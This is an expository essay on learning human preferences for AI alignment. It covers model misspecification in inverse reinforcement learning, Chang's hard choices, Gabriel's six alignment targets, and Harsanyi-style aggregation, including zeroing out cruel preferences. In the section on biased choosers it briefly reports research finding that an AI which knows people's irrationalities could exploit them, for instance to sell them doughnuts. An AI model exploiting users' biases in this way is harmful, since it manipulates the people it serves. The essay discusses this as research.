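### When the model of people is slightly wrong

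In practice, designers assume a model of how people choose, such as noisy rationality. The danger is misspecification, where the assumed model doesn't match how people really choose. In a 2017 essay, Steinhardt and Evans called inverse reinforcement learning promising but listed several ways it could go wrong.

A machine can be wrong about what someone knows. If a man walks to a café that has already closed, a machine that assumes he knew will infer that he wanted a walk. A machine that doesn't account for forgetting may infer that a woman who keeps forgetting her password likes resetting it. A machine can also be wrong about what counts as an action. When someone attacks a pilot and the pilot hits back by reflex, it is unclear whether the blow is evidence of anything the pilot values.

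Procrastination shows how a wrong model can produce confident errors. Psychologists often explain it with hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward loses much of its value over the first short delay and little over later delays. One version divides a reward by 1 + d, where d is the delay in days. A person offered $100 in 30 days or $110 in 31 days compares 100/31 ≈ 3.2 with 110/32 ≈ 3.4 and chooses to wait. Thirty days later, the same person compares 100/1 = 100 with 110/2 = 55 and takes the $100.

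Steinhardt and Evans simulated a writer with nine days to finish a tedious paper, who relaxed until the last possible day and then wrote it. One algorithm modeled her as rational apart from random noise. After she had relaxed for six days, it assigned a very high probability to her caring less about the paper than about avoiding the work. When she wrote the paper, the algorithm treated all nine days as noise and returned to roughly its original estimate. Another algorithm, which allowed for hyperbolic discounting, never assigned a high probability to her not caring.

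The machine that better predicts someone's behaviour may still be wrong about what they want. Suppose someone does a boring task for 99 days to achieve something important on day 100. A machine that models them as enjoying boring tasks will predict their behaviour correctly 99% of the time. A machine that models their goal correctly could reach 100%, but a small error in its model of their plan might bring it below 99%. A programmer who chose the more accurate machine would then choose the one that was wrong about what the person wanted.

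### How large the error can get

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out exactly which errors the usual models of people can tolerate. A machine that assumes perfect choice tolerates none, while one that assumes noisy rationality tolerates many more. It will still find the best policy for the environment where it learned, as long as people take the best available action more often than any other. If only its value for β is wrong, it will also rank every other policy correctly. For example, if Ana's β is 1 and the machine assumes 2, it will underestimate the strength of her preference for coffee by half, but it will still bring her coffee.

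This guarantee holds only for positive values of β, so it does not rule out the tea-loving Ana. It also does not cover anyone whose most frequent action is a mistake, such as a daily smoker who wishes they could stop.

The machine's errors about a person's circumstances can be worse. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, proved that if the machine is even slightly wrong about what a person's actions lead to, or about how much the person discounts the future, the reward function it infers can be very far from the true one. Published estimates of how much people discount the future vary widely.

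Ana's café, where half the coffees are hot and half lukewarm, shows why. An order there is worth 1 to her on average, but suppose the machine estimates that 51% of the coffees are hot. It might then infer that a hot coffee is worth 100 to her and a lukewarm one −102, since 0.51 × 100 − 0.49 × 102 is about 1. At the true odds, those values make an order worth 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 102 = −1. If the machine later corrected its error of one percentage point but kept those values, it would conclude that she should stop ordering coffee, even though she likes it.

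The example requires absurdly strong feelings about temperature, which a sensible prior would make very unlikely. Skalse and Abate accept that limiting the possible reward functions might remove some of their worst cases, but warn that the limits must not exclude the true reward function. They also prove that a tiny change in observed behaviour can correspond to a huge change in the reward function. Some of these cases hardly matter. If Ana picks coffee 50.5% of the time, an error of one percentage point can reverse her inferred preference, but she is so close to indifferent that she would hardly mind getting the wrong drink.

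Hyperbolic discounting is a further difficulty because most algorithms assume that people discount exponentially. Skalse and Abate (2024) proved in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* that behaviour generally does not give a machine enough information to find the best policy for people who discount hyperbolically.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reached a more hopeful conclusion. They began with a bad result of their own: when actions can vary continuously, a bias too small to notice can cause a very large error in the inferred reward. To prove it, however, they had to place the bias on exactly the actions the machine happened to observe. Real biases are unlikely to be so well aimed. Under milder conditions they proved that

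expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × D,

where D measures how far the model's predicted choices differ from the person's real ones, and c is a positive constant that depends on how sharply choices respond to rewards. If researchers halve D, they also halve the limit on the error, so better psychology leads to better inference.

The main condition is that a stronger preference never makes someone less likely to act on it. Someone who already prefers chocolate to vanilla, for example, should not switch to vanilla because chocolate gets better. Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation problem where this condition fails, but many common biases satisfied it. They then tested simulated biases in grid worlds and in Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft, along with a natural bias derived from real players' data. In these tests, small errors in the model of the person did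 not lead to large errors in the inferred reward.

The two sets of theorems are compatible. Hong and colleagues assume that only one reward function fits the person's behaviour best, while Skalse and Abate's worst cases depend on many fitting equally well, which they say is usual in practice. The hopeful result is therefore more useful for a game with a handful of known features than for a machine that has to learn everything a person cares about. Also, nobody can measure D without already knowing what the person truly wants, because D compares the model with the person's choices given those wants. A model with β = 2 predicts every drink the tea-loving Ana takes as long as it is combined with a reward function that favours coffee, but its predictions are badly wrong when it is given her real love of tea.

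### Experiments on biased choosers

Some researchers have tried building known biases into the machine's model. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman did this for false beliefs and hyperbolic discounting in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015). Their simulated character walks through a small town with a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a doughnut shop. On one walk, the character heads for the café by the shortest route but passes a doughnut shop and goes in there instead. On another, the character takes a longer route that avoids the doughnuts and reaches the café.

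In the main test, the character ended up with doughnuts on two walks and at the café on one. A model without hyperbolic discounting inferred a preference for doughnuts. The full model gave a 59% probability that the character preferred the café, because a long detour makes sense for someone who expects to give in to temptation. Of 50 people who saw the same three walks, 54% also thought the character preferred the café.

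Evans and colleagues present this as agreement between the model and human judgement, but the support is weak because 54% is barely more than half. In a separate experiment, 120 people who already knew that the character usually preferred the café gave the highest ratings to explanations that mentioned temptation. These tests can show that a machine interprets behaviour roughly as people do, but not that people interpret it correctly, because nobody can check what an invented character really wants.

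Building in biases one at a time requires a list of them, and psychologists keep finding more. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, asked whether a neural network could learn the planner from data. They simulated twelve kinds of chooser, including short-sighted, overconfident and easily tempted ones. The choosers moved around 14-by-14 grids in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties, and the algorithms inferred the rewards from 8,000 demonstrations. The researchers then planned the best route using the inferred rewards and measured how much of the maximum true reward it earned.

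| How the algorithm modelled the chooser | Average share of the maximum reward |
|---|---|
| Assumed perfect choice | 67.0% |
| Assumed noisy rationality | 79.7% |
| Learned the planner from 7,000 demonstrations with known rewards | 89.5% |
| Learned planner and rewards together, starting near rational | 86.4% |
| Learned planner and rewards together, with no such start | 2.6% |

Learning the chooser's biases worked better than assuming the wrong ones, but only when the algorithm was given extra data or a suitable starting point. One successful method needed thousands of cases in which the researchers already knew what the chooser wanted. The other began with a network trained to imitate a rational chooser, which amounts to a normative assumption that people are roughly rational. Without either, the algorithm earned almost no reward.

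That unaided algorithm was also the best at predicting behaviour. When the researchers moved the walls and kept the rewards the same, it predicted 72.4% of a perfectly rational chooser's moves, compared with 63.6% for the version that started with a near-rational planner. The experiment demonstrates Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem in practice, because the algorithm found a planner and a reward function that together fitted the behaviour well, although the reward function was almost useless on its own.

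Using a neural network also reduced performance. For a perfectly rational chooser, an exact planning method earned 98.1% of the maximum, while the network trained on known rewards earned 86.9%. Shah and colleagues concluded that, at least for the foreseeable future, machines would need a middle way between learning everything from data and relying on known biases. Networks have improved greatly since 2019, so the gap may well have narrowed. Better networks still need a starting assumption, though, because that need does not come from a weakness in the network.

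A machine that has an accurate model of a person's bias can use the bias as evidence of what the person wants. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), two rewards lie near a dangerous hole. A rational person stays away whichever reward is larger, so an observer learns nothing about the rewards. An optimist takes the risk and goes for the larger reward, so an observer who knows about the optimism can tell which one is larger.

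An AI could also use this knowledge against people. *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (Gorman and Armstrong, 2022) models a recommendation system given different amounts of information about its users. It concludes that an AI is more dangerous when it knows people's irrationalities than when it knows their values, however powerful it is. A machine that can predict exactly when someone will give in to doughnuts could help them take another route or use the prediction to sell them doughnuts. Russell's machine would have no motive to exploit this weakness, but it would need to know about it to serve people well.

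### Learners and language models

Later work considers people whose behaviour changes as they find out what they like, such as someone who tries many kinds of film before settling on thrillers. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026), which Russell co-wrote, models such a person as a learner whose average loss from poor choices shrinks towards zero. A machine can serve this learner almost as well as they serve themselves by assuming that their latest choice was the best one. But it cannot reliably learn more than which option is best. Once the viewer watches almost nothing but thrillers, there is little evidence about whether they would prefer a comedy or a documentary.

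The machine can learn more if the viewer's estimates become accurate but their choices stay noisy, because how often they choose each option then shows how strongly they prefer it, as with Ana's drinks. Both results assume that the viewer eventually finds out what is best for them. This assumption fails for someone who settles on thrillers without ever trying the musicals they would have loved, and a machine could not tell from their viewing that it had failed.

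*Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) extends Evans and colleagues' approach to attention. People plan with a simplified picture of their surroundings and can overlook things that matter, so the method tries to estimate from their behaviour what they tend to miss. This could help distinguish a driver who doesn't notice a cyclist from one who notices but doesn't care.

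Large language models are another possible source of normative assumptions. They learn from writing in which people explain one another's motives, so they might pick up the shared assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann say behaviour cannot supply. Some evidence suggests that they do not apply these assumptions well. *Mimicry without understanding* (2026) tested language models on choices between currencies, including cases where people's behaviour clearly revealed nothing about their preferences. Someone who takes two US dollars over one yen, for instance, may have no fondness for dollars. The models still treated what people did as a guide to what was preferable. The paper suggests that scientific studies describing human biases may make language models more biased, because the models learn the behaviour and ignore the judgement that it was a mistake.

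Researchers have also used language models in place of human choosers, because they can tell a model what to prefer and then check what an algorithm infers. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) estimates a model's preferences and its decision errors together. The joint estimates predicted new choices better than assuming that the model acted perfectly on the preferences it was given. They also did better, by a smaller margin, than assuming that the model had those preferences but made errors when acting on them.

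The language models may have acquired somewhat different preferences from the ones in their instructions. The paper notes that the differences might instead arise from how instructions turn into choices, from tasks that do not clearly separate one preference from another, or from a faulty assumption about how the models decide. Even though the experimenters had written the preferences themselves, they could not tell from the choices alone which explanation was right.

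## The objection that preferences are the wrong thing to serve

Some critics would object even to a machine that learned people's preferences perfectly. People can prefer things that a machine should not provide, and they may have no preference on some matters.

### Six possible targets

In his 2020 article on AI and values, the philosopher Iason Gabriel compares six things that designers could align a machine with. Suppose Leo tells his machine at ten in the evening, "Keep me awake until this report is finished." What the machine does depends on which of the six it is aligned with.

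| Target | What the machine might do |
|---|---|
| Instructions | Sound a siren whenever he nods off |
| Expressed intentions | Make coffee and help him get through the report |
| Revealed preferences | Put on videos at eleven, because he always stops work then to watch them |
| Informed preferences | Suggest bed, because he would choose that if he knew how much faster he works in the morning |
| Interests | Press him to sleep for his health, even if he would knowingly give up the sleep |
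| Values | Refuse to help, if the report will deceive his clients |

A machine that obeys instructions literally will give people what they asked for even when it isn't what they wanted, as happened to Midas. Serving their intentions avoids this problem, but people sometimes intend harm, and a fast machine will face situations about which nobody has formed an intention.

Revealed preferences are practical to use because the evidence is available and economists have studied it for decades. Gabriel gives several reasons not to rely on them alone. Behaviour is reliable evidence only about choices people actually face, so it provides little evidence about rare emergencies. People also prefer things that harm them, because of ignorance, addiction or a desire to hurt themselves. They have preferences about other people's private lives, and some want to see others fail. Some people have adapted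 their wishes to poor options, as Jayamma had at the brick kiln. More fundamentally, he sees no clear reason why the choices people happen to make should decide what a machine ought to do.

Informed preferences would correct Leo's ignorance, but a well-informed person can still want to harm himself or others. Some philosophers reply that a rational person must also have worthwhile aims, so someone who devoted their life to counting blades of grass would be irrational however much they knew. Gabriel thinks this idea is too disputed to build on. People agree more widely about interests such as health, shelter and friendship. But serving interests could still mean wronging someone, since stealing may be in a thief's interest and a whole town might benefit from punishing an innocent man to prevent a riot.

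Gabriel therefore favours values, meaning principles about what a machine ought to do. These can leave room for the other targets, for instance by letting people direct their machines as they wish unless doing so would harm someone. He looks for principles that people with different moral beliefs could each accept as fair, for their own reasons. He doesn't propose finding the true moral theory and installing it, because people would go on disagreeing about it and those who chose it would dominate the rest.

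Russell's machine belongs between the third and fourth rows of the table, because it uses behaviour as evidence but is meant to allow for people's mistakes. Gabriel's points about ignorance and addiction therefore count less against it than his points about malice and resignation.

### What one reward function leaves out

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Tan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues against treating preferences as fundamental. It first claims that a single reward function represents even one person poorly.

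The usual reward function, like the one in the assistance game, scores each step separately and adds up the scores. Suppose Ana gives her neighbour £20 on Friday. If she promised it on Monday, she is keeping her word; otherwise, she is giving a gift. A reward that depends only on Friday's situation gives both the same score. A designer could add "promised on Monday" to the description of Friday, but would have to foresee everything in the past that might matter.

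A function that scores whole histories avoids this problem. Russell's preferences rank complete futures, so the complaint applies more to common algorithms than to his definition. But Tan and colleagues point out that such a flexible function can explain any behaviour, just as Ana's choices can always be explained by saying she wanted exactly the drink she picked each time.

Tan and colleagues also think people's preferences have gaps. In their example, someone can stay in a democracy and risk severe poverty, or move to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. That person may be unable to say that either option is better, or that the two are equally good. Yet a function that gives every option a number has to give one a higher number or give both the same number.

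### Two careers and a pay rise

Ruth Chang, a philosopher at Oxford, has contributed most to the argument for such gaps. She rejects the assumption that one of two options must be better than the other, worse than it or equal to it. In an interview, Cherwell's *Ruth Chang* (2026), she says this assumption holds for lengths and weights but not for values.

Suppose Maya is choosing between a career in law and one in graphic design.

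1. She judges that neither career is better for her than the other.
2. The law firm adds £500 a year to its offer. Law with the rise is better than law without it.
3. She is still torn, and does not judge that law with the rise is better than design.
4. If the two original careers had been equally good, anything better than one would also be better than the other, and the rise would have settled the matter.
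5. So the careers are neither better, worse nor equal.

Chang calls such options "on a par". They differ greatly in kind but are close in overall value, so a large enough improvement to one of them would still decide the choice.

No way of giving each option a single number can represent Maya's judgements. If neither career was better before the rise, their numbers must have been equal. The rise would then make law's number larger than design's, but Maya denies that law is now better.

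A minority of philosophers still hold that all hard choices come from ignorance. On their view, one career is better and Maya doesn't know which. That would explain why £500 doesn't help, and nobody knows how a career will turn out. Chang answers with a smaller case, which *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence* (Goodman, 2021) sets out in numbered steps like those above. Someone has tasted both an apple pie and a lemon sorbet and cares only about which tastes better to them. They may find neither tastier, and still find neither tastier when the pie comes with whipped cream, even though they agree the cream improves it. It is hard to see what they don't know, which makes the ignorance view difficult to believe.

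The lack of a common unit does not explain why these choices are hard. A column in the New Statesman (2021) observes that the pleasure of playing with a puppy and the joy of holding one's newborn have no common unit. Most parents could still rank them without much trouble.

Making a machine uncertain about Maya's preferences does not reproduce her judgement. Suppose it assigns equal probability to law being worth 60 to her and design 50, and to the reverse. Each career averages 55. If the rise is worth 1, it brings law's average to 56, and a machine that maximises the average will choose law. It could ask her first, as the gardening machine did, but she would truthfully answer that neither is better.

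Goodman concludes that Russell's three principles fail because parity leaves people without "anything like a reward function" for a machine to learn. He also cites psychological research suggesting that people often construct preferences while answering a question. For example, they may favour one option when asked to choose and the other when asked to name a price for each. So if Maya takes the law job, a machine cannot conclude that she preferred it all along. But Goodman accepts that the usual model may work well in many situations. Maya may be torn between the two careers, but she prefers either one to a year of flu, so a machine can still learn some of her preferences.

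### What a machine could do with a hard choice

The repair closest to Russell's approach is to give the machine several reward functions at once. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2025) suggests that each function represent one reasonable way for the person to weigh what matters, like the two weightings in Maya's case. The machine then treats an option as better only if it scores higher on every function.

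| Law firm's offer | First weighting | Second weighting | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rise | Law 60, design 50 | Law 50, design 60 | Hard choice |
| Rise worth 1 | Law 61, design 50 | Law 51, design 60 | Hard choice |
| Rise worth 11 | Law 71, design 50 | Law 61, design 60 | Law |

These are the same numbers that the uncertain machine averaged. That machine treats one weighting as correct but is uncertain which, while this one treats both as acceptable. Somebody still has to decide which weightings belong in the set. If the set is too narrow, the machine will settle choices that Maya finds hard, and if it is too wide, the machine will hardly ever recommend anything.

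Listing the options that no other option beats in every respect would not be enough. Wang points out that the list would include both preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake, because preventing the Holocaust is not the better option with respect to getting cake.

Decision theorists have a standard argument that gaps in preferences are irrational because they leave people open to exploitation. Suppose Maya holds the law offer with the £500 rise. She doesn't think it better than design, so she agrees to swap. She doesn't think design better than law without the rise either, so she swaps again and ends up £500 a year worse off. Tan and colleagues cite the philosopher Elliott Thornley's reply that Maya can avoid the loss by refusing any option worse than one she has already turned down. She would then decline the second swap without having to rank the two careers.

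Chang wants machines to recognise hard choices and hand them to people. In *Human in the Loop!*, she argues that people may toss a coin when the ranking of options is merely uncertain, but that in a hard choice, how the options compare never justifies a coin toss. She described what should happen instead at Oxford in February 2025, two weeks before Russell spoke in the same series. According to Cheng's *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium*, a person facing a hard choice can commit or drift. Maya commits if she puts herself behind some feature of the law, such as defending tenants in court, and Chang thinks this makes law more valuable for her. She drifts if she takes the job without doing so.

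On her first day at the law firm, Maya behaves the same whether she committed to law or drifted into it. But if a design job comes up a year later, having committed would give her a reason to stay that she would otherwise lack. The machine therefore has to find out which she did. Chang adds that the machine cannot act on even an accurate prediction that Maya would commit to law, because the extra value exists only once she has committed.

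Philosophers dispute whether commitment creates value. The practical advice is easier to accept, because a machine that enrolled Maya in law school based on a forecast would have made a decision she might well want to make herself.

Chang also wants machines to work directly with judgements about value. A hiring program that looks for CVs like those of current staff, for example, uses resemblance as a stand-in for being good at the job, and may reject people for belonging to the wrong group. She thinks each machine should specialise in one kind of evaluative problem.

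Her proposal suits decisions that people make slowly and rarely. But a self-driving car has to divide risk between its passengers and other road users many times a minute, and handing each hard choice back to the driver would be dangerous. Wang also sees nothing wrong with picking arbitrarily between a holiday in Lisbon and one in Barcelona.

### Reasons, roles and agreements

Second, Tan and colleagues claim that people build their preferences from reasons and values. Suppose Ana chooses a small flat over a larger one across town because the small one is near her mother, and then her mother moves. A machine that recorded only which flat she preferred would keep recommending the small one. De Font-Reaulx's model of Miriam and the vaccine was meant to deal with this kind of problem.

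Tan and colleagues propose modelling a decision in three stages. The person first judges the flats separately on closeness to family, space and cost, then weighs these values against one another as far as possible, which may leave gaps, and finally decides. The first stage is hard because many values are not visible features of an option. To judge whether an action was helpful, for example, a machine has to work out what the other person was trying to do. Tan and colleagues think language models may have learned part of what such words mean from the way people use them.

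They would also replace noisy rationality with the assumption that people make sensible use of limited time and memory. This might supply the normative assumption that Armstrong and Mindermann showed a machine needs, because if Ana reliably ordered a drink she hated, she would not be using her time and memory sensibly.

Their third claim is that a machine should follow norms suited to its social role rather than satisfy preferences, and that the people it affects should agree on those norms. A self-driving car should obey the rules of the road, and a general assistant should meet the standard of a good assistant. Such an assistant would not assume it knows what its user wants, and would help with a hard choice without pretending that one option is best. It would give the user's values priority over a passing request and leave those values room to change. It would also try to talk an angry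 user out of hurting someone, and refuse to help if that failed.

Tan and colleagues argue that developers already work this way, though they don't describe it that way. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a model towards answers that human raters prefer. But they usually ask the raters how well an answer follows the instructions, or whether it is harmful, rather than which answer they would like for themselves. The raters are applying a standard for assistants, and their "preferences" are evidence of that standard.

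Agreement matters because people dispute the standards. Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2019), in *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*, apply Chang's ideas to a dispute over Amazon's face-recognition system. When the American Civil Liberties Union used it to compare members of Congress with arrest photographs, the system produced false matches, 40% of them for people of colour. Amazon replied that the test had used a lower confidence threshold than it recommended for such a serious purpose. More accurate software would not settle whether "safe" means safe when customers follow the manual or safe for anyone the police might film. Dobbe and colleagues want the affected groups to have a say in such choices, and ways to register dissent, throughout design, training and use.

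Wang objects that norms for a role produce hard choices too, so replacing preferences with norms does not get rid of them. Goodman's discussion of fair hiring supports this. One definition of fairness requires that qualified men and women have the same chance of a job, and that unqualified men and women do too. Another requires the employer to hire men and women at the same rate. Suppose half the male applicants are qualified and 30% of the female ones. If a qualified person's chance is t and an unqualified person's is f, the hiring rates are

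men: 0.5t + 0.5f
women: 0.3t + 0.7f.

These are equal only when t = f, which means ignoring qualifications altogether. "Be a fair recruiter" is a sensible norm for the role, but the machine can't follow it until someone has chosen between the definitions.

### How far a wider sense of "preference" helps

Defenders of Russell can answer much of this with his definition of preferences. Tan and colleagues include him among researchers who target self-regarding preferences, meaning preferences about what would be best for oneself. But his definition also includes concern for other people and wishes about one's own wishes. A smoker who would rather not crave cigarettes ranks futures without the craving above futures with it, so a machine that learned his whole ranking would have a reason to help him quit. If Leo cares about honesty, his ranking counts against deceiving his clients, and wanting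 machines to obey agreed norms is also a preference.

On this reading, the claim that people build preferences from reasons is advice about how to infer preferences. Russell could adopt the three-stage model of Ana's flat without changing his first principle. Tan and colleagues come close to this reading when they write that preferences can serve as proxies for values, though they deny that preferences should be the target.

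Defenders also argue that somebody has to choose what replaces preferences. In practice, the company that builds an assistant will usually write the first account of what a good assistant does. Roles also have a poor history, since for centuries the accepted norms for a good servant included not complaining. Tan and colleagues recognize that many social norms are oppressive, so they ask for fair agreement instead of existing custom. They suggest using norms that people would agree to when actual negotiation isn't possible.

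Working out what people would agree to requires knowing a lot about what they want. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025), which continues this line of work, accepts that a machine can seldom compute an ideal agreement and proposes approximations that take less computation and suit particular situations. A machine managing a queue, for instance, might normally apply "first come, first served" and consider everyone's claims only when someone collapses. The proposal assumes that agreements aim at mutual benefit and measures benefit by people's preferences or welfare, so it still relies on preferences, at least as evidence.

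*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) takes the idea of agreement more literally and would govern AI agents through legally enforceable contracts rather than rely on their benevolence or preferences. One advantage is that courts already know how to handle contracts. But a contract mainly protects those who sign it, and the people who draft it can forget things, as Midas did when he made his wish. An agent that cared only about the wording would be pursuing a fixed objective, as in the standard model, even where the wording left out something important.

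The wider definition does not solve Maya's case. The theorem that turns a ranking of futures into numbers requires a person to be able to compare every pair of futures. If Maya has no ranking of the two careers, adding her moral concerns and her wishes about her wishes may not produce one. Using a set of reward functions would keep most of Russell's approach but would change what "provably beneficial" means. A guarantee that Maya is no worse off would have to hold under every weighting in the set. If she would have chosen law and the machine put her into design, she would be 10 worse off under the first weighting, even though the two careers have the same average. Leaving the decision to her would satisfy the guarantee.

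It also doesn't settle what a machine should do when it helps form the preferences it serves. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that people partly construct their preferences through interaction, so a system's success in satisfying the preferences they express can't show whether it respects them or has shaped what they want. Russell could reply that most people would rather not be manipulated, and that this preference counts too. That gives the machine a reason to hold back at the start, but it is less clear what protects someone whose dislike of manipulation was the first thing to change. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) proposes richer, "thick" models of value for both institutions and AI systems, which would at least give designers something to check against besides the user's latest wishes.

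Gabriel's question about authority also remains unanswered. A definition of preferences broad enough to include a person's concern for strangers also includes their grudges, and a person's wish that a rival suffer does not seem to give a machine even a weak reason to bring that about.

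## Whose preferences count, and what to do with cruel ones

Stuart Russell's first principle covers everyone's preferences, so his machine has to serve the hated rival as well as the person with the grudge. This gives him a reply to critics who say that behaviour reflects harms people tolerate. People who suffer a harm usually mind it, so a machine that counts their preferences has a reason to prevent it even if everyone else acts as if it were acceptable. In the town where everyone drove to work, for example, it would help people cut the traffic. How well the reply works depends on whose preferences the machine counts and how it combines them.

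### Adding up preferences

The usual starting point is a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. It begins with a modest demand, that a machine should not choose a plan if another plan would be better for someone and worse for nobody. Economists call a plan that meets this demand Pareto-optimal. Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, summarise what Harsanyi proved: if everyone agrees on how likely each plan is to lead to each outcome, a Pareto-optimal plan is one that maximises a weighted sum of people's utilities. For two people, the sum is

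w₁U₁ + w₂U₂,

where U₁ and U₂ measure how well the plan satisfies each person's preferences, and the weights w₁ and w₂ stay fixed.

We can see why by plotting each plan as a point on a graph, with one person's expected utility on the horizontal axis and the other's on the vertical axis. The machine can also choose between two plans by lottery, which makes every point on the line between them available. The available points therefore form a solid shape with no dents. Any point on the shape's upper right edge is the furthest the machine can go in some direction, and each direction corresponds to a pair of weights, one for each person.

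The theorem does not determine which weights to use. Suppose 1,000 drivers each gain 5 from driving, and the wind carries all their fumes to 100 people in a valley, who lose 40 each. With equal weights, the sum is 5,000 − 4,000 = 1,000, so the machine lets them drive. If each person in the valley gets double weight, the sum is 5,000 − 8,000 = −3,000, and the machine stops them. Both plans are Pareto-optimal, because switching from either to the other would make somebody worse off.

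Harsanyi had a separate argument for equal weights. He imagined someone comparing societies while believing they had an equal chance of being anyone in them, with that person's tastes and circumstances. Such an observer would rank the societies by average utility. But averaging requires a common scale for different people's utilities, and a person's own ranking does not supply one. Doubling all of Ana's utilities leaves her ranking unchanged but doubles her influence on the average. Russell also lists "utility monsters", which the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined in 1974. They get so much more utility than other people from anything they receive that maximizing total utility would mean giving them nearly everything.

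A machine that serves everyone will therefore prevent a tolerated harm only if the victims' weighted losses exceed other people's gains. It would clean the air in the first town but not in the valley, if everyone is weighted equally. This will not satisfy critics who think some harms are wrong whatever the totals.

### When people expect different things

Harsanyi's theorem assumes that people have the same expectations, but they often don't. Critch and Russell use the example of a robot that will divide a cake between Alice and Bob to show what changes when expectations differ. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0, and neither cares what colour it is. Although each knows what the other thinks, Alice is 90% sure that the cake will be red and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green.

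If the robot halves the cake, each gets 20. Suppose they tell it instead to give Alice the whole cake if it is red and Bob the whole cake if it is green. Each sees a 90% chance of getting the whole cake and so expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, which means both prefer this rule. No fixed weights could produce it, because the robot would give Alice the whole cake only if she had at least two thirds of the total weight, and would give it to Bob only if she had at most one third.

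The weights therefore have to change as the robot observes the world. It multiplies each person's weight by the probability that person gave to what it has just seen. If the weights start out equal and the cake is red, they become 9:1 in Alice's favour. After three observations like this the ratio would be 729:1, and Bob's wishes would hardly affect what the robot did. Russell, Critch and Nishant Desai wrote a 2018 version of the result, which Russell summarises as weighting people in proportion to how correct their predictions turn out to be. The calculation resembles the one for Ana's coffee order, but it changes how much each person counts as well as the machine's predictions.

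This policy is efficient only by Alice's and Bob's own beliefs. Whatever the colour, the bet produces a total of 30, while sharing produces 40. Someone who thought red and green equally likely would expect Alice and Bob to get 15 each from the bet, less than the 20 each would get from sharing. By Alice's beliefs, Bob's side of the bet is worth only 3. Both agree to the bet because each thinks the other is wrong about the colour.

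That does little harm with a cake. But a machine that managed a country's water for decades could end up ignoring people whose forecasts had been poor, including those who never had a chance to go to school. Critch and Russell show what well-informed partners would accept in advance, which is useful for a treaty or a joint venture, but they don't show that the arrangement is fair to people who never agreed to bet. A designer could keep the weights fixed, but Alice and Bob would then each expect less than they could have had.

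### Leaving out cruel preferences

A machine that counts everyone's preferences has to decide how to treat the cruel ones. Suppose Victor would gain 3 from seeing Nell lose 2. The sum is 3 − 2 = 1, so the machine should arrange Nell's loss. If Nell would lose 4, the sum would be −1 and the machine would refuse. But a second spectator who enjoyed it as much as Victor would bring the sum to 2, and the machine would go ahead.

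People can want others to be better off or worse off. In dictator games, one person receives some money and can share it with a stranger who cannot punish them for keeping it all. Edge's *Antisocial Preferences* reports that people often give some away. It also discusses experiments in which people pay to make others worse off.

Russell proposes to "zero out" preferences of the second kind. He follows Harsanyi, who argued in 1977 that a morality based on goodwill towards others gives us no reason to count ill will. The machine gives no weight to Victor's pleasure in Nell's loss, so the sum becomes 0 − 2 = −2 and the machine leaves Nell alone, however many spectators there are. It still counts Victor's other preferences in full, such as how he likes his coffee.

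Applying this filter requires knowing why people want things. A shopkeeper who hopes that a rival's shop will close may want the customers or may want the rival to be miserable. The machine could try to find out whether the shopkeeper would be content to have the customers while the rival did well in another town. Someone who wants a burglar in prison may want to feel safe, which should count, and may also want the burglar to suffer for what he did, which apparently should not. Punishment is a harder case because many people would deny that this second wish is cruel.

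Correcting people's mistakes would not remove cruelty. In *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, Harsanyi says ethics should use informed preferences, so a man with pneumonia who asks for the wrong medicine should count as preferring the right one. Harsanyi also sets aside "spurious" preferences, such as a compulsive hand-washer's wish to wash again, or a taste someone has talked himself into because it is fashionable. But Victor may know exactly how Nell feels and enjoy her feeling that way.

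Excluding some preferences gives power to whoever decides which ones to exclude. Heath (1988), in *von Neumann/Morgenstern Decision Making and Harsanyi's Theory of Justice*, argued that Harsanyi's theory was inconsistent and potentially hostile to individual freedom because it left out decisions that people make rashly or in strong excitement. The objection is weaker against a filter for cruelty, which protects Nell's freedom as well as limiting Victor's influence, but somebody still has to decide which wishes are cruel.

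The economist Ng argues that social decisions should instead ignore "non-affective" altruism and malice, meaning goodwill or ill will towards others that does not change how the person who has it feels. Victor enjoys Nell's loss, so this rule alone would not remove his gain. But it would exclude some goodwill that Russell would count. Suppose two patients need a hospital's last bed. A famous patient would gain 10 from it, and five distant admirers each value her treatment at 1, though it would not make them feel any happier. An unknown patient would gain 12. Russell's filter removes only ill will, so the famous patient wins by 15 to 12. Under Ng's rule, the unknown patient wins by 12 to 10. Ng's rule seems fairer here because it does not give people a better claim to treatment for being popular.

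### Envy, pride and positional goods

Russell finds envy and pride harder to deal with than sadism. Suppose Carl cares about his own well-being, c, and is also bothered when Dora's well-being, d, is higher than his. If e measures how envious he is, his utility is

c − e(d − c) = (1 + e)c − e × d.

Dora's well-being has a minus sign in Carl's utility, just as Nell's would in Victor's. If e is 0.5, a loss of 2 for Dora adds 1 to Carl's utility. Pride has the same form, because a proud person gains from being ahead. This is presumably why Russell's slides list pride and envy alongside sadism as preferences that should be given zero weight.

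Envy and pride, unlike sadism, are part of ordinary life. Some things are positional goods, which people value partly because others lack them, such as the best view in town or first place in a race. A machine that ignored pride would miss much of what a runner gets from winning, even though the other runners had agreed to compete. *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* lists positional goods among the open problems, separately from the preferences of "evil individuals".

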